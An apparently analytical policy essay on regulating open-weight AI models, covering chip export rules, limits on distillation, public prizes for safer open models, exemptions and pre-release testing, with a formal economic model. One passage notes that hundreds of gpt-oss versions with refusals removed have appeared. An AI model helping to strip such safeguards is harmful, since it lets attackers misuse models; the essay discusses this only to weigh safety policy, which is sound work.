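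EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) says delays at the two Chinese companies could give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their professional customers. American cloud companies may also gain, because the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but largely excludes buyers headquartered in the United States. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. If that makes computing cheaper, the leading labs will also benefit.

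The rule applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, and it slows closed Chinese models as much as open ones. It could fail if Chinese labs get enough chips by other routes. In January 2026, BIS made one of those routes easier by replacing a presumption against selling chips like the H200 to China with case-by-case decisions. Labs can also learn to build capable models with fewer chips. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

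### Limits on distillation

Besides banning accounts, closed labs can make distillation harder by giving answers that are less useful for training. The Business Times reports that their safeguards are already working. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the safeguards may have delayed the model by a month or two. The new computing rule could push the release into 2027.

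GLM-5.5 is the best evidence so far that distillation matters to the lag, although that evidence comes from one unnamed person. It also shows the trade-off unusually clearly, because the labs that set up the safeguards also gain when Z.ai is late.

Honest customers bear some of the losses. Lambert and Xu complain that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when people used it to improve other models. American open-weight developers lose as well, because they too need permission to train on the best closed models' answers. Their legal position is uncertain. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports only that US officials say some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections.

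A narrower limit would protect the public with less benefit to the labs. If a lab blocks advanced questions about hacking and biology but lets customers train on its other answers, a competitor's model can learn accounting from those answers without learning how to write exploits. Anthropic's filters may already have had some of this effect on Kimi K3. But labs have little commercial reason to restrict only the dangerous topics, because they most want to protect the skills customers pay for.

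### Public money for safer open models

Governments could also pay developers to make open models safer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes three proposals for the United States. The largest is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay a fixed sum to any American lab once it publishes a model that meets set standards of performance and safety. The government would take no shares in the labs. Hedlin also wants government agencies to prefer secure American open models when they need to customise a model or run it on their own computers, and suggests that closed labs sell American open-weight developers the right to distill their models.

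Taxpayers would bear the cost, which Hedlin estimates at tens of billions of dollars. That seems about right for a frontier model, given what Anthropic spends on computing. The rules would benefit open-weight developers, the companies that host their models, and customers who want a cheaper alternative. Closed labs would lose part of their premium, although they could recover some of it by selling distillation rights.

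Funding wouldn't give more time to prepare, as the other proposals would, and a strong American open model could even shorten that time. Hedlin argues that Chinese models will spread abroad anyway, so safer ones should compete with them. A strong American open model would also help in negotiations. If the United States proposed safety rules for open models but had none capable enough to fall under them, China could reasonably suspect an attempt to hold back its industry.

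The main weakness of a prize for safer models is that attackers choose their own models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. An attacker could also download GLM-5.3. The prize helps ordinary users, but it protects against criminals only if it leads to lasting safeguards that Chinese developers also adopt. It would do more for safety if the government paid for tamper resistance and withheld the prize from models that passed only ordinary tests.

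### Whether open models should be exempt

The EU already excuses open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues against these exemptions. Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas, is not hostile to open research, having previously worked as a lawyer at Ai2, the maker of Olmo.

Open developers can cause the same harms as closed ones, including copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. Atkinson therefore argues that they should get special treatment only if openness can be shown to bring much larger benefits, and finds that the usual claims about competition don't establish this. Books3, a collection of pirated books meant to help small developers compete, appeared in 2020, but a handful of very rich companies still dominated the market five years later. Large companies have often used open software against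 each other, as IBM did with Linux against Microsoft and Google did with Android against Apple.

Atkinson would keep one exemption, for nonprofits whose main purpose is research, provided they forbid commercial use, require people who build on the work to share it on the same terms, and give access only to verified researchers. Neither Meta nor any of the leading Chinese labs would qualify. A model released under the exemption wouldn't be open-weight in the usual sense, because the public couldn't download it.

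The evidence on competition has changed since Atkinson wrote in 2025. Open-weight models now process most of the tokens on two large gateways, though Atkinson's point that most consumers prefer a convenient service still holds. The legal argument is largely about copyright, contracts and privacy, so it doesn't establish what a developer should have to do about hacking or biological risks.

Cost is the strongest argument for exemptions. Suppose the tests and paperwork for one model cost $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion a year, and 10% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. A nonprofit that gives its model away can't recover the cost through higher prices, as a closed lab can. Atkinson concedes that open development could become "prohibitively expensive and complex" without exemptions, but considers its benefits too uncertain to justify legal leniency.

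Both sides have a point, but exempting open-weight models would satisfy neither. It would excuse a rich company such as Alibaba from the rules even if its model were dangerous, while a small start-up with a closed model would bear the full cost of compliance. Exempting less capable models instead would protect most start-ups and universities without letting developers avoid the rules by releasing their weights. Small developers of highly capable models would still need help paying for compliance.

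### A formal model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a developer might respond to exemptions like the EU's. In its game, a generalist has already built a general-purpose model with performance α₀, and a specialist, such as a legal-software company, can fine-tune it to a higher performance, α₁. The two share the revenue, which the paper sets equal to α₁ for simplicity.

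A regulator first announces an openness threshold θ and a penalty p. The players then agree on the generalist's share of the revenue, δ. Next, the generalist chooses an openness level ω, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything is public and free to use). If ω is below θ, the model counts as closed and the generalist pays p, the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from. Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

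The generalist's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p if ω is below θ

The first part is income. As the model becomes more open, the generalist gives up its share of the revenue, δ, and gains reputation worth ε. The second part is the cost of preparing the model for release, which rises with its performance. The third is the cost of running the model for customers, at a rate c. This cost falls with openness because users run the model themselves.

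The specialist's payoff is

(1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)² ÷ ω − cα₁ω

The middle part is the cost of improving the model. It becomes very large as ω approaches 0, because the specialist can't do much with a model it can barely access.

The main result is the penalty at which the generalist stops keeping the model closed and opens it as far as the threshold:

p = θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

The amount in brackets is the generalist's lost revenue and preparation costs from full openness, minus its gains in reputation and savings on hosting. Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and θ is 0.5. The generalist then opens the model once the penalty passes 0.67 if α₀ and α₁ are both 1, or 3.35 if both are 5. With a penalty of 1, the developer of the weaker model would therefore open it, while the developer of the stronger one would pay the penalty and stay closed.

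Qiu and colleagues find that when the base model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both players, because openness lets the specialist improve the model and increases the revenue they share. When the base model is stronger, the rule can help the specialist only at the generalist's expense. They also find that if the penalty is too small for the threshold, the model stays closed and the rule costs money without achieving anything. If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the generalist may not release the model.

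These rules reward openness, while most of the rules now in dispute would make it more expensive. Suppose the regulator instead charges p for publishing the weights of a model above the threshold. A leader with a strong model would have kept it closed anyway, so it pays nothing. In this simple game, the charge falls entirely on competitors that would otherwise have published their weights, and they must either pay or change their plans.

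The game leaves out much of what matters to both claims. It doesn't include harm from misuse, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider safety. It has only one generalist, so it can't show a leader earning more because a rule delayed a rival. It also omits reasons for publishing other than reputation, such as selling chips or undercutting a competitor. Its numbers are therefore illustrations, but the finding that leaders can absorb a penalty more easily than followers doesn't depend much on the details.

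### Rules that buy time without lengthening the lead

A rule creates the least conflict between safety and competition if it slows only dangerous models and slows the leading labs as well. The proposals differ a great deal on both:

| Proposal | Limited to dangerous abilities? | Slows leading closed labs too? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | No | No |
| Testing of all capable models | Yes | Yes, though usually by less |
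| Tiered or delayed release of weights | Yes, if the tiers depend on ability | No |
| Chip and remote-computing controls | No | No |
| Limits on distillation | Only if they cover dangerous subjects alone | No |
| Public funding | Doesn't slow any model | No, but adds competition |

Testing does best on these two questions, and giving defenders access to closed models during the test could improve it further. Suppose a lab finishes a closed model today and an open developer will match it in 5.5 months. If both models must spend a month in testing, the closed one goes on sale after one month and the open one appears after 6.5, so the lab's lead is still 5.5 months. But if defenders can use the closed model during its test, they have 6.5 months to prepare instead of 5.5, without any increase in the lab's lead. This works less well if the open developer can't start distilling the closed model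 until it goes on sale.

The threshold should depend on what a model can do, and it needs regular review. If it stays fixed while defences improve, it will eventually keep harmless open models off the market and protect the leading labs with no safety benefit. A restriction on a particular ability should also end once equally capable weights are public and cannot be recalled, unless a new release would add some other danger.

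Testers need to be independent of the labs. Constellation Research suggests a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. It could hire specialists faster than a government agency, but its members would fund it, and the largest AI labs would probably have the most influence over its standards. Open-weight developers and security specialists would need seats on its board, and no lab should be able to choose who tests its model or a competitor's.

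Free testing would remove much of the advantage large firms have when every developer faces the same testing costs. At $5 million each, tests for 20 models a year would cost $100 million. A 0.15% charge on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, would cover that, and the percentage would be lower if all the large labs shared the charge. The tester should also have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, by which it must object with reasons or let the developer publish. Otherwise, an understaffed agency could block open models by being slow.

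None of this helps a developer whose open model fails a fair test. A closed lab may be allowed to sell a model with the same abilities behind filters, and it will then earn a premium because its open competitor is off the market. A government could accept that for the sake of safety, or it could tax part of the premium and spend the money on fixing the software and hospital equipment that the delay was meant to protect.
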